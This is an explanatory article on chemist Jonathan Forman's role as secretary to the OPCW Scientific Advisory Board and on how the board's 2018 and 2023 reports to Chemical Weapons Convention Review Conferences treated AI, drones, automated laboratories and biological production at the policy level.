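# Jonathan Forman and the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's reports to the Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conferences

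## How the Convention reviews science, and what Forman did as secretary

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, came into force in 1997 and binds 193 countries, called its States Parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. A Director-General leads the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat). The Secretariat collects declarations from the States Parties and sends inspectors to check them. About every five years the States Parties hold a special session, called a Review Conference, to review how the Convention operates. Before each one, a Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) of 25 independent experts reports on developments in science and technology.

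Jonathan Forman, a chemist, was the SAB's secretary from 2013 until about the end of 2019. He supported the board's report to the Fourth Review Conference, in 2018. The board wrote its report to the Fifth, in 2023, after he had left.

### A ban that turns on purpose

Article II of the Convention uses two definitions instead of a list of forbidden substances. Forman set them out in *Science, Technology and the Fourth Review Conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017), a talk to delegates of the sister treaty on biological weapons. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals, whatever its origin or method of production. A chemical weapon is any toxic chemical, or any precursor (an ingredient for making one), unless its holder intends it for a purpose the Convention allows and keeps it in types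 and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The definition also covers equipment for deploying toxic chemicals as weapons, even when empty, as Forman and Kelle note in *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific* (2022).

Neither definition names a substance, so the ban already covers chemicals that nobody has made yet. Such a chemical becomes a chemical weapon as soon as someone intends it as one. No list could cover every new chemical. The registry that Forman showed on his slides in 2017 was gaining about 15,000 chemical substances and sequences a day. The board likewise concluded in OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018) that the number of new chemicals keeps growing fast and that the Convention's broad scope covers them.

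The Convention's three schedules list chemicals for verification, meaning the declarations, inspections, sampling and analysis by which the OPCW checks compliance. Forman and Kelle explain that negotiators built the schedules from the military arsenals of the twentieth century to give inspectors a manageable set of chemicals to follow. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with a history as weapons and some key precursors. Many chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 have large legitimate markets, so they are dual-use in the ordinary sense that the same substance or plant can serve peaceful and hostile ends. Chlorine is on no schedule, though investigators have implicated it as a weapon in Syria. Between 1993 and 2022 the States Parties updated the schedules once, adding four groups of nerve agents after the poisoning of the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in 2018.

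The Convention therefore already covers a newly discovered poison, but verification can still fall short because inspectors may have no declaration to check, no reference data and no tested method for finding it. Much of the science review is about these verification problems.

### From Article VIII to the Review Conference

Article VIII, paragraph 21(h) of the Convention requires the Conference of the States Parties to review scientific and technological developments that could affect the Convention, and to direct the Director-General to set up an SAB so that he can pass on specialised advice. Paragraph 22 provides for the Review Conferences and requires them to take relevant science and technology into account. Paragraph 6 obliges the OPCW to consider how it can use scientific advances in its own verification work. The board therefore considers how a technology might help a weapons programme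 as well as how it might help inspectors.

The 25 members come from 25 different States Parties. Tang (2018), in *Overview of the SAB's Report to the 4th Review Conference*, gave the other rules: at most two consecutive terms of three years, a chair and vice-chair whom the members elect, and one or two meetings a year since 1998. A session is short (the one in March 2018 ran from Monday to Friday), so much of the detailed work happens elsewhere. Temporary working groups, which combine board members with outside experts, study one subject for a fixed term. Workshops bring in people the board would not otherwise meet. For the 2018 report the board drew on these:

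| Type | Subject | Date and place |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | Convergence of chemistry and biology | November 2011 to November 2013 |
| Working group | Education and outreach | November 2012 to September 2014 |
| Working group | Verification | March 2013 to May 2015 |
| Working group | Investigative science and technology | First meeting in early 2018 |
| Workshop | Chemical forensics | Helsinki, June 2016 |
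| Workshop | Medical countermeasures and emergency response | Paris, September 2016 |
| Workshop | Emerging technologies | Rio de Janeiro, July 2017 |
| Workshop | Trends in chemical production | Zagreb, October 2017 |

Convergence, the subject of the earliest group, means the merging of methods from chemistry, biology, computing and engineering, so that an advance in one field changes what is possible in another. The European Union paid for the four workshops. The board also drew on its regular sessions, on scientific literature and patents, and on its answers to five requests for advice from the Director-General between 2013 and 2017. Findings from one stage could determine the topics of the next. The SAB's chair, Timperley, said that the content of the Rio workshop came from the findings of the working group on verification.

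According to the OPCW report, the review from 2013 to 2018 included 27 meetings and workshops, 453 presentations and briefings, and 32 reports, which are large numbers for an advisory body that meets so seldom. Total attendance was 747, made up of 289 people, many of whom came repeatedly. They came from 58 States Parties, about three in ten of the Convention's members, so most member countries sent nobody. The figures show that a well-connected group of specialists was at work for five years, but they don't measure how good its advice was.

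The board drafts its report after gathering the evidence. In October 2017 the Director-General told the board to be "forward thinking, innovative and bold" in drafting it. According to an OPCW briefing for diplomats in March 2018, the board would hold a last meeting that month and deliver the report to the Director-General in April. He would respond in May, and the chair would present the report in June to the working group preparing the conference. The finished report is dated 30 April 2018 and has 83 pages, made up of a short summary with recommendations and a long technical annex.

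The board reports to the Director-General, who forwards the report to the States Parties with a written response. In the response, he can endorse a recommendation or leave it for governments to consider. In 2018 both documents went to the Review Conference, which met from 21 to 30 November. Only the States Parties can change a schedule or an inspection rule, and they are not obliged to follow the board's advice.

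### Forman's part

Forman earned a PhD in chemistry at the California Institute of Technology, finishing his graduate studies in 1996 according to the World Science Forum's *Dr Jonathan Forman* (2019). He then worked on diagnostic tests and other biochemical assays for a series of biotechnology companies, and later as an independent consultant. In March 2013 he became the OPCW's first Science Policy Adviser, a Secretariat post whose holder is also secretary to the SAB. He now works at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory. According to the laboratory's biography of him, he coordinated the whole scientific review between the Third and Fourth Review Conferences.

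He also had to explain the results to diplomats, most of whom are not scientists. For this he started "Science for Diplomats", a series of sessions held alongside OPCW meetings. *Science for Diplomats* (2014), his talk at an early session on 26 June 2014, covered scientific discovery, technology development and the role of the SAB. The next year he spoke on the subject again in *Science, Technology and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015), at a workshop for diplomats at the OPCW's laboratory in Rijswijk. In 2018 the board recommended that the series continue.

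The briefings before the Fourth Review Conference give the fullest record of what delegates heard. In the December 2017 talk, Forman said it is a mistake to look for a single field of science that matters to the Convention. Chemical weapons involve physics, materials and engineering as well as chemistry, and the definition of a toxic chemical applies however the chemical was produced. He urged his audience to look beyond "scientific labels". He also contrasted the advanced science of the day with the allegations then before the OPCW, which concerned chlorine, sulphur mustard and nerve agents, all of them old. He used this contrast to argue for practical advice over speculation.

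The March 2018 briefing included a long presentation by Timperley on the board's findings and a quiz in which diplomats could talk, pass notes and use their phones. They had to say whether a particular chemical, biological material and device were each "good" or "bad". Under the general purpose criterion, the answer depends on what someone intends to do with the item. To illustrate this, one slide showed that 60 per cent of the 2015–2016 publications involving Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled, were in toxicology, pharmacology, biochemistry and pharmaceuticals, including work on countermeasures and chemotherapy. The slides name only Timperley as a speaker, but the opening part reuses much of Forman's December material, so he probably contributed to it.

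In June, Timperley, Tang and Forman (2018), in *Developments in Science and Technology*, gave the preparatory working group a rule for following a field as wide as science: "Prioritize capability." They added that the Secretariat and the board must engage experts and be visible in scientific communities. A month later Forman, in *Scientific Advisory Board Recommendations to the Fourth Review Conference* (2018), took the OPCW's Industry Cluster, which deals with questions of the chemical industry, through the report's advice section by section. He gave them two tests for a new technology:

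- What can it do that matters to the Convention, whichever discipline it comes from?
- Has anyone shown that it can do this, or is it only possible in principle?

Artificial intelligence was on the list of fields that he presented as increasingly relevant, next to computational chemistry, remote sensing and unmanned systems.

The first test keeps a reviewer from missing a chemical development because it appeared in a computing journal. The second guards against alarm over speculative risks. The board had complained in its annex that many publications on convergence dealt with what was theoretically possible and few with what was realistic. But a board that waits for a demonstration before it takes a risk seriously, and writes its main report every five years, can be late in a field that changes within months. The board's remedy was a standing "watching brief" between reports, and how well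 that works depends on how quickly the people watching can raise concerns.

### Who wrote the reports

The SAB wrote both reports, so their judgements cannot be Forman's alone. The board wrote in 2018 that it had prepared the report itself and that its members had "contributed equally" to the review. This mattered because the Director-General had told members that the report's value lay in "the independent expert voice the SAB provides", and Forman was on the Director-General's staff. Both tests Forman gave to industry delegates come from the board's recommendations, and he put the first in quotation marks on his slide.

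Forman did more than take notes. Whoever coordinates a five-year review has some influence over what the board hears, and PNNL lists several journal articles about the board's advice that he co-wrote with SAB members. Readers can't separate his contribution from the members' in the published reports.

Forman was no longer secretary when the SAB prepared its 2023 report to the Fifth Review Conference. PNNL and the International Science Council's *Dr. Jonathan Forman* give January 2020 as the end of his OPCW post; other biographies give 2019. By June 2022 Peter Hotchkiss was representing the OPCW at a workshop on AI in chemistry that the SAB held with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). In their published account of the workshop, in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry*, Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues (2023) identify Hotchkiss as Science Policy Adviser and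 secretary to the SAB, and Forman as a former adviser. Hotchkiss still held both roles when Clapham and Hotchkiss published *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* (2025).

The 2023 report may still have drawn on some work from Forman's time as secretary. The working group on investigative science, which studied how to collect and authenticate evidence of chemical attacks, first met shortly before the 2018 report came out and completed its own report in December 2019, at the very end of his tenure. For the 2018 report, the board drew on every working group since the previous conference. If it did the same in 2023, its materials included the investigative group's findings. Forman also took part in the 2022 workshop from outside the OPCW, as one of IUPAC's representatives on the organising side, and moderated some of the discussions.

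### What he has argued under his own name

Forman's most personal statements are about scientific advice itself. *Chemistry and Diplomacy*, his article on disarmament and education, describes disarmament as a partnership between scientists and policymakers that must overcome problems of communication and trust. In "What Happens After the Science Review?", a talk he gave in Geneva on 10 August 2018 at the same event as Tang's, he said frankly that the answer is often "not much". Of the 19 recommendations of the working group on convergence, he pointed out, 13 were to continue monitoring and four were to engage with stakeholders, advice that is easy to accept but changes little.

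Firmer proposals ran into other obstacles. The board had recommended since 2007 that the OPCW add relevant unscheduled chemicals to its analytical database, a case Forman used to show that timing can matter as much as merit. Another recommendation, to treat any process that forms a chemical as "production by synthesis", challenged national policies. He also showed a chart of oil prices since 1947, because the price of oil affects whether biological production of chemicals can compete, whatever security experts think of it. He advised fellow scientists to be patient, since science is one of many things that governments weigh. But he thought recommendations could have effects without a formal decision.

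Forman has less on record about AI. While still at the OPCW, he told UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, that people must learn to shape a digital world, "not fear it". Writing with Kelle in 2022, he was more guarded. They argue that chemists use AI and automation to search a practically endless number of possible molecules, and that this brings innovation and faster discovery along with "further security concerns". They then list what recent attackers had used, none of it cutting-edge: chlorine, crude sulphur mustard, a burning sulphur mine, and nerve agents in assassination attempts. They add that a weapons capability takes expertise, resources and tacit knowledge as well as a molecule.

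This is good evidence about attacks up to 2022 but weaker evidence about later ones, because the tools that might lower the need for expertise were only starting to appear. Forman and Kelle do not claim otherwise, and they expect both low-technology attacks and new science to remain problems. They think the outcome will depend more on what the States Parties do than on the technology they possess.

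The account of the 2022 workshop comes closer to recommending policy. Saeed and colleagues, including Forman, expected AI's role in chemistry to keep growing and wanted the emphasis on its benefits. They also called for ethical guidance against misuse and for training to help chemists recognise dual-use risks, and they thought that tighter security around the software "may be appropriate". This proposal to restrict scientific tools is mildly worded, and the account has eight authors, so the proposal is at most a position that Forman could accept.

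Forman's most recent statement concerns the use of new technologies to find out who carried out an attack. Taylor (2025), in *PNNL Experts Share Their Insights*, reports on a June 2025 forum in Washington, where Forman's panel saw promise in AI tools that correlate many streams of information, provided investigators can trust them. Forman said new technologies can powerfully support such work but "cannot simply replace traditional forensic approaches and standards" when governments decide whom to hold accountable.

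## What the 2018 report said about AI, automation and convergence

In 2018 the board saw AI mainly as a tool for the OPCW's own work. The main text of the OPCW report, which holds the recommendations, mentions AI in only two of 56 paragraphs. In paragraph 13 the board listed it among the advances that could help the OPCW verify compliance, and in paragraph 18 among the fields that the board and the Secretariat should keep assessing. The board gave its reasoning in the annex, where paragraphs 66 to 75 cover big data and AI. Drones, sensors and biological manufacturing take up much more of the annex's 353 paragraphs.

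### AI for chemists and inspectors

Chemists had used AI since the 1950s, the board noted, but its potential had grown greatly with deep neural networks, which learn patterns from large sets of examples. The annex covers five main uses:

- searching the scientific literature
- predicting a chemical's properties, including its toxicity and what the body does with it
- discovering new chemicals and planning how to make them
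- matching the results of sampling to reference data, or to other samples of the same chemical
- recognising objects in photographs

Inspectors could identify a chemical by matching its data with reference data, and a match with an earlier sample could connect one incident with another. The board gave the example of phone apps that diagnose a crop disease from a picture of a leaf, and suggested that similar software could identify munitions or laboratory equipment in inspection photographs. With computer models of chemical behaviour, laboratories could run fewer tests with toxic materials, though they might still need experiments to confirm a prediction.

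In paragraph 35, the board also argued that effective verification takes more than judging a single inspection. It wanted the Secretariat's analysts to combine all relevant information about a site and a country, including declarations, inspection reports, satellite images and open sources. It proposed modest practical steps, such as redesigning the forms for industry inspection reports so that staff could load whole reports into the OPCW's verification database as searchable documents. Data-mining software would otherwise have had little material to analyse.

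Paragraph 73 lists two hurdles to adopting AI, which are getting adequate training data and validating it. Both had come up in July 2017 at the board's workshop in Rio de Janeiro. According to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Workshop on Emerging Technologies* (2017), participants discussed electronic noses, which are arrays of gas sensors that respond to a vapour with a pattern of signals. The device can identify the chemical only after an algorithm has been trained on known examples, so its reliability depends on the data and the algorithm. An OPCW tool would probably be harder to train, because chemical attacks are rare and provide few examples.

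Another speaker in Rio, George Harris of Basil Leaf Technologies, explained how to use AI in places with no network connection. Developers run the computationally demanding analysis in advance and load the result onto a phone, tablet or watch. The company had built a portable medical device this way for a competition that required it to tell with at least 70 per cent accuracy whether a user had any of 13 conditions. The board discussed using the method for health monitoring in paragraph 211 of its report, and added that a medical expert would have to interpret the results.

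One discussion group in Rio considered the risks of handing big data to AI, but the risks it recorded all concerned managing and protecting data, such as evidence kept on cloud servers. No session dealt with software that designs molecules or plans their production. The board went further in its report, warning in one sentence of paragraph 73 that AI had "dual-use potential" because it could give people access to procedures for producing toxic chemicals. The board asked the Secretariat to keep monitoring chemical applications of AI.

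The warning was sound but easy to miss, because it appears only in the annex, which the OPCW issued in English alone. A delegate who relied on the main text, or on the OPCW's short guide to it, *Scientific Advisory Board's Recommendations to the Fourth Review Conference*, would not have seen it. The warning was also narrow. The board had listed toxicity prediction and chemical discovery as uses of AI, but it did not discuss whether someone might combine them to look for new poisons, as researchers did in a 2022 experiment. The board's advice on staffing was mild. In paragraph 75 it asked the Secretariat to give "due consideration" to expertise in informatics and AI when evaluating what capabilities it needed, but it suggested no posts or budget.

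### Sensors, drones and automated laboratories

The advice on automation was more detailed and drew heavily on recent missions in Syria, Libya and Iraq. In Rio, the OPCW inspector Katarina Grolmusová described the difficulties of such missions. Customs and transport rules can delay equipment or keep it out, and inspectors may have only a short time at a site. Their samples may be impure, and they have to authenticate videos and witness statements. A technology that works in a laboratory may be of little use to them if it needs a steady power supply or is hard to ship.

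In paragraph 38, the board recommended adding remote and automated monitoring technologies to the list of equipment approved for inspectors. The joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations in Syria had already used some of these, including "smart" seals and cameras that transmit their pictures. The International Atomic Energy Agency had shown the value of remotely monitored seals. The board expected such equipment to reduce the need for inspectors on site.

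The board's advice on drones drew on material from Rio. Jorge Andrés Díaz of the University of Costa Rica flies miniature mass spectrometers, which identify chemicals by the mass of their molecules, into volcanic plumes. He suggested in Rio that a similar aircraft could detect chemical warfare agents, and that it would need about an hour's flying time and a range of three to five kilometres. The board repeated these figures in paragraph 175 and argued that such drones could help keep OPCW staff safe while they collect evidence in contaminated or hostile places. Díaz had demonstrated the method on volcanic gases, and the board wrote only that it "might" work for scheduled chemicals.

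The report also described obstacles to using drones for detection and sampling. Exhaust from a petrol engine can disturb the readings, an electric motor shortens the flight, and the draught from the rotors can interfere with sampling. A Dutch team that had tried to build a detection drone had reported these problems in Rio. The board therefore advised the Secretariat to decide what it needed unmanned systems for, and then to test available ones in training exercises.

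A discussion group at the Rio workshop also raised a legal obstacle, noting that environmental monitoring could reveal more than a routine inspection is allowed to examine. It concluded that such data were unsuitable for routine industry inspections and better suited to investigations of alleged attacks. The board mostly agreed, recommending satellite images for planning non-routine missions. But in paragraph 165 it went slightly further than the workshop, adding that images could also be used for routine inspections where security concerns make a site hard to reach.

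Drones were also the report's clearest example of a potential threat. In paragraph 34 the board recommended monitoring the development of drones that carry payloads for permitted purposes, in case someone adapted them to deliver chemical weapons. It was concerned partly because manufacturers were promoting remote-controlled systems for releasing riot control agents, and a user could substitute a more harmful chemical.

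The report also discussed continuous flow chemistry, a form of laboratory automation in which chemicals react as they move through a chain of small connected units, often with instruments checking the product along the way. The board thought this could help the OPCW's laboratories make reference standards and learn how industrial chemicals react, so investigators would know what to look for in samples. It remained concerned that small reactors would make illicit production easier to hide, but noted that ordinary glassware takes up little room too, and that anyone misusing flow systems would have to solve the same technical problems as legitimate users.

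3D printing could supply small parts and consumables during a mission, once printers became faster and easier to transport. The board saw no advantage in 3D printing over traditional methods for making chemicals, but it accepted that printed equipment might make a clandestine laboratory easier to set up.

Before the Rio findings reached the 2018 report, the board used them in advice to the Director-General on new and repurposed technologies. That advice, in OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Sixth Session* (October 2017), is worded much like the workshop report, and the main text of the 2018 report uses the same wording again. *Innovative technologies for chemical security* (Forman, Timperley and colleagues, 2018) later presented the workshop to chemists. Pure and Applied Chemistry's *In this issue* (2018) lists 31 authors for the paper, with Forman first and Grolmusová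 among them. The paper came out in October 2018, six months after the board's report, so it mainly spread the findings rather than supplying them to the board.

### When is a chemical "produced by synthesis"?

States Parties must declare plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals, even if the chemicals are on no schedule, and the OPCW inspects some of these plants. One reason is that an owner might convert such a plant to make scheduled chemicals. Part IX of the Convention's Verification Annex applies this requirement to chemicals "produced by synthesis". That description clearly covers a traditional chemical plant, but less clearly covers a fermentation plant that uses modified microbes to turn plant matter into the same product.

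By 2018, whether biological processes count as synthesis had become a practical question. According to paragraph 11, companies had scaled up these processes enough to make organic chemicals in quantities that should be declarable. If fermentation is not synthesis, two plants could make the same chemical in the same amount and only one would have to be declared. In paragraph 20, the board advised that "synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical. This fits the Convention's definition of a toxic chemical, which applies however the chemical is produced. The board had given the same advice in 2012, and its working group on verification had upheld it in 2015.

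The broad reading could bring in many plants that have little to do with chemical weapons. The board's solution was to interpret the term broadly and then sort the plants by relevance. The Secretariat would assess whether a type of plant could be converted to make scheduled chemicals, and the result would show whether to exempt that type or to review the thresholds for declaration and inspection. Volume alone is a poor guide to risk, because some plants that make highly potent medicines resemble the facilities that handle Schedule 1 chemicals, yet produce too little to be declarable.

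The board did not think that biological production had made the traditional warfare agents easier to obtain. It knew of no case of anyone making the Schedule 1 nerve or blister agents, or their precursors, biologically, and it judged in paragraph 11 that biological processes offered no advantage for making them. Toxins were different because living things already make them, but the board still rated the threat of their misuse as low at the time.

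The board had good reasons to be cautious about the wider claims. Biological production of bulk and fine chemicals had grown less than its previous report predicted, partly because cheap oil kept the older processes competitive. Growth had been mainly in specialty products such as flavours and fragrances. Selecting and testing microbes for industrial fermentation also takes a long time. Researchers who engineered a yeast to make opioids found that it made none under the conditions used to brew beer. The board called the view that synthetic biology removes the need for skill "somewhat misleading", because the new methods require different skills.

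A company needs a process that is reliable, large-scale and cheap, but the board acknowledged in paragraph 6 that someone with hostile intent may need none of these things. This is probably why it limited its judgement to traditional agents and current technology, and asked the Secretariat to keep monitoring closely. The board also observed that a biological plant may look unfamiliar to inspectors, but one that makes something highly toxic would still need the containment and safety measures they know from chemical plants.

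### Possible and demonstrated capability

The two tests that Forman gave industry delegates come from paragraphs 22 and 54. Paragraph 22 puts capability before scientific discipline, and biological production illustrates the reason. Scientists call work in this area metabolic engineering, synthetic biology, gene editing or directed evolution, and the board recommended treating all of these as one set of ways to develop microbes that make chemicals. A reviewer who followed each one separately could easily miss that they lead to the same capability.

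The Rio participants had a stricter version of the test in paragraph 54. A tool had to be "fieldable", meaning that it met the needs of a real mission. Forman led the discussion group on how to evaluate new technologies, and the group concluded that hearing about inspectors' needs had been essential.

In a case from the workshop, Oscar Björnham of the Swedish Defence Research Agency combined satellite measurements with a computer model to reconstruct how a toxic cloud spread after Islamic State set fire to a sulphur plant in Iraq in 2016. The results could be compared with ground measurements and reported injuries. Preparing the data set took several weeks, so although the method had been demonstrated for investigators, its use by emergency services was only a possibility.

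Asking for a demonstration would have helped anyone who uncritically accepted the earlier forecasts for biological production. It also kept the board from promising inspectors wearable chemical sensors that one speaker in Rio thought were about ten years away. The board suggested using the Gartner hype cycle, a chart of how expectations of a new technology rise, collapse and recover.

In paragraph 340, the board acknowledged that some technologies had made unexpected jumps since the last Review Conference. It cited gene editing, AI and drones as significant recent advances. All three had existed for decades in less advanced forms.

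Asking for the same demonstration of benefits and risks also tends to make reviewers recognise a technology's benefits sooner than its dangers. The Secretariat can fly a detection drone in an exercise, but nobody can responsibly demonstrate a new chemical weapon, so evidence of a risk is likely to come from an attack or from a limited experiment that leaves out the most dangerous steps.

The board itself did not always wait for proof. In paragraph 120 it criticised the practice of adding chemicals to Schedule 1 only after a known weapons programme, because this could leave the OPCW "caught by surprise". Its advice on drones was also precautionary. The rule is therefore best read as requiring clarity about the strength of the evidence, while leaving room to prepare for something that nobody has yet done. The recommendations lack an agreed sign that a technology has moved from one category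 to the other. This matters most for AI, because companies were already making their algorithms available for others to build on, as the board noted in paragraph 74.

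## What the 2023 report said, and how the assessment of AI changed

The board gave AI only a minor place in its 2018 report. In its report to the Fifth Review Conference, which the OPCW issued in February 2023, the board discussed AI in the opening pages, calling it a "highly disruptive cross-cutting technology" in paragraph 10. The users it had in mind had also changed from mostly inspectors and analysts to mostly chemists, and the board worried more openly that some of them might mean harm.

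### A smaller review, finished in September 2022

The board had less material to draw on than in the previous review. Paragraph 5 lists 19 reports, 227 presentations, and 21 meetings and workshops with a combined attendance of 546 people from 50 States Parties. There were about half as many presentations as in the previous review, and two workshops instead of four. The Director-General had sent one new request for advice, on new types of nerve agents, compared with the five listed in the 2018 report.

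The pandemic probably explains part of the drop. A working group on biological toxins, set up in early 2021, first met in person at its fifth meeting, in June 2022, according to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Sixth Session* (2023). The board met in person only twice that year.

Some of the evidence dated from Forman's time as secretary. The 2023 annex summarises, topic by topic, the findings of the working group on investigative science, which had made 36 recommendations.

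The board used its second meeting of 2022, from 26 to 29 September, mainly to finalise the report. Subgroups worked on their own scientific topics, and then the whole board went through all the recommendations until every member agreed. The need for consensus may be one reason why the board asks the Secretariat to "consider" something in so many of the recommendations. The published report and the Director-General's reply, OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), are both dated 22 February 2023.

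The public version has no references to the scientific literature. The board explained in paragraph 6 that it had removed them "for clarity" and that States Parties could ask for a version with references. This is an odd choice for a report whose annex calls for scientific advice to be transparent about its evidence (paragraph 250). Outside readers can't easily check a claim about AI or see how many papers support it.

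### What the board heard in The Hague

The board's main source on AI was probably the workshop it held with IUPAC at OPCW headquarters on 16 and 17 June 2022. Saeed and colleagues list 30 participants, including 16 board members, so most of the people who agreed on the report in September had attended.

The speakers were enthusiastic about the software but open about its limits. Marwin Segler of Microsoft described programs that plan how to make a chemical as idea generators for competent chemists. They were openly available, but they were poor at predicting the right reaction conditions and whether an experiment would succeed or work on a larger scale. Connor Coley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added that a planned route still leaves most of the practical laboratory decisions to the chemist. The software also did worse on chemicals unlike the medicines that made up most of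 its training data, and Coley counted nerve agents among the hard cases. He thought the dual-use concern was obvious but "should not be overblown".

Richard Bourne of the University of Leeds spoke about reactors that choose and run their own experiments. One had carried out 46 experiments in 37 hours to find the most efficient conditions for a reaction. Bourne asked whether an automated cycle of designing, making and testing could be used for chemical weapons research, and suggested that it might also help destroy dangerous chemicals with fewer people nearby.

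Bourne's reactor finds good reaction conditions, which was one of the things that planning software did badly. Segler expected the software's gaps to shrink as data accumulated and as chemists combined the software with robots. So the limits that speakers described in 2022 were real, but they applied to separate tools, and people were already combining those tools.

### Speed as the main concern

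In paragraphs 11 and 33, the board singled out the risks that AI could make it easier and faster to discover new toxic chemicals and to find new ways of making them. Paragraph 33 adds that robotic platforms could automate both the design and the production. The annex describes "laboratory robots" that make chemicals more reproducibly and efficiently, and one platform that used route-planning software and had produced 15 small molecules of medical interest.

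Both risks are more of a problem for verification than for the ban itself. Paragraph 11 refers specifically to toxic chemicals outside the schedules. If people can design these chemicals faster than laboratories can prepare for them, inspectors fall further behind.

In the annex the board also gave reasons why progress might be slower than the headlines suggested. Organic chemistry datasets were still small, according to paragraph 41, and route-planning software is limited by the quantity and quality of its data. Regulators did not yet accept the newest models for predicting toxicity as readily as older, better-tested ones. But the board expected "further major progress", and the annex gave examples of fast change. Methods for predicting toxicity that had been state of the art in 2016 were already becoming obsolete, and a drug that AI had discovered and designed had reached its first clinical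 trial in under 30 months.

The OPCW issued this annex in English only, like the one in 2018. Delegates who read just the main text would have learned about the risks this time, an improvement on 2018, but not about the shortage of data.

The recommendations devote as much space to the benefits of AI as to its risks. The board thought AI could strengthen verification, speed up research on medical treatment after exposure to chemical weapons, and help companies replace hazardous chemicals or reuse waste. Little had been published about the nerve agents added to Schedule 1 after the Skripal poisoning, and the board thought AI might also fill gaps in knowledge about them. The board's first recommendation, ahead of any on AI, addressed the lack of data on these agents.

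The advice on verification, though, had become vaguer. In 2018 the board had suggested particular jobs for software, such as recognising equipment in inspection photographs. The 23 annex paragraphs on informatics and AI in the 2023 report are almost all about chemists' work, such as finding drugs, predicting properties and planning production. Elsewhere the report has a few concrete examples for investigators. In a US project, AI analysis of readings from mobile chemical sensors cut false alarms by 75 per cent. The board also wanted the laboratories that work with the OPCW to use machine learning to classify unknown samples by their impurities, which can help show where a chemical came from.

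### An experiment that produced no chemicals

Paragraph 36 of the annex mentions an experiment published in March 2022 but does not name the researchers, who were from the US company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and its partners. Their drug-discovery model took six hours to propose about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent, but none of the molecules were made.

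Sean Ekins, who led the company's team, presented the work at the Hague workshop. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reported that the researchers had called their experience "a wake-up call". They wanted developers to control access to their models, and they wanted a hotline for reporting suspicious work and better ethical training for students, particularly in computing. They also warned that few checks would stop someone from ordering a dangerous chemical from a commercial supplier.

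Critics thought the alarm was out of proportion. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the idea of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough such agents. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, accepted that the experiment was a wake-up call but argued that the Convention would still ban any such chemical used as a weapon, and that an attacker would find the traditional agents easier to make than an untried one. Their view has some credibility because one of them, Cédric Invernizzi, also co-wrote the paper on the experiment.

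The experiment showed that the model was easy to redirect, but nobody tested how toxic the molecules were. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of cancer drug research, makes this distinction. In the terms Forman gave industry delegates in 2018, redirecting the model was a demonstrated capability, while the molecules' toxicity was only a possible one.

The critics are right about an attacker who only wants a poison that works. The attacks that Forman and Kelle listed in 2022 all used old chemicals. The critics' argument is weaker for a government with good laboratories that wants an agent inspectors would not recognise, because such a government would accept some extra work to get a new chemical. The experiment does not show that such a programme would succeed, but it suggests that finding candidate chemicals is unlikely to delay one, which supports the board's concern with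 speed.

### Printing, biology and delivery

The board was more worried about 3D printing than it had been in 2018. Printers still could not make chemical warfare agents directly, but they could make some production equipment and parts for delivery devices. They had also become cheaper and easier to use, and many industries had gone from printing prototypes to printing finished parts. The board wanted the Secretariat to keep in touch with the bodies that coordinate export controls on missile technology and dual-use goods.

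Brackmann and colleagues, writing in the same month that the board finalised its text, were less alarmed than the board and concluded that 3D printing had not developed in the way people first feared. The two views differ less than they seem to, because the board's evidence concerns what printers can make, and the annex gives no case of anyone using one for a chemical weapon.

The board's assessment of biotechnology changed more sharply. In 2018 it had rated the threat of toxin misuse as low. By 2023 it considered a number of toxins outside the schedules "a growing area of concern", because new methods had made them much easier to obtain and had spread to more people and organisations. It thought this made outside monitoring "exceedingly difficult", and in paragraph 73 of the annex it called for discussions leading to an international system of governance. In paragraph 37 it made a much milder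 recommendation, that the OPCW continue investigating how synthetic biology and metabolic engineering may affect verification. The board did not return to its earlier advice on what counts as "produced by synthesis", although the biological production of chemicals had kept growing.

Besides drones, the advice on delivery systems covered "(semi-)autonomous weapons systems", which paragraph 55 adds to the technologies to monitor. Crop-spraying drones had better batteries and could carry more, and facial recognition had become widely available, which raised the possibility of attacks on particular people. The board recommended regular contact with international bodies that follow these technologies more closely than the OPCW does.

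Detection drones had made some progress too. The annex lists nearly the same obstacles as in 2018, but since 2019 a manufacturer had been selling a drone with a built-in gas detector, designed to sample undisturbed air. The detector covered only a few common gases, so it was still unclear whether drones could reliably find chemical warfare agents.

### The two reports side by side

| | 2018 | 2023 |
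|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | Two mentions in 56 main paragraphs; ten annex paragraphs, shared with big data | Five of 70 main paragraphs mostly about AI; 23 annex paragraphs on informatics and AI |
| Risks named | Access to procedures for producing toxic chemicals (annex only) | Faster discovery of toxic chemicals, faster route-finding, automated design and production |
| Benefits named | Verification, data analysis, image recognition, fewer tests with toxic materials | Verification, medical countermeasures, safer chemicals, less waste |
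| Action asked for | Keep assessing AI; consider whether the Secretariat needs AI expertise | Monitor AI closely; consider its risks and how the OPCW could use it |

The board's requests for action changed least. It had come to see AI as highly disruptive, with "significant potential to be weaponised", yet it still asked the Secretariat mainly to monitor and consider. It proposed no budget, deadline or staff for this. It did not ask for a working group on AI, though it recommended that the Director-General consider one on chemicals that act on the central nervous system and suggested another on tracing the origin of chemicals. At the September session, it proposed a workshop on emerging technology in general.

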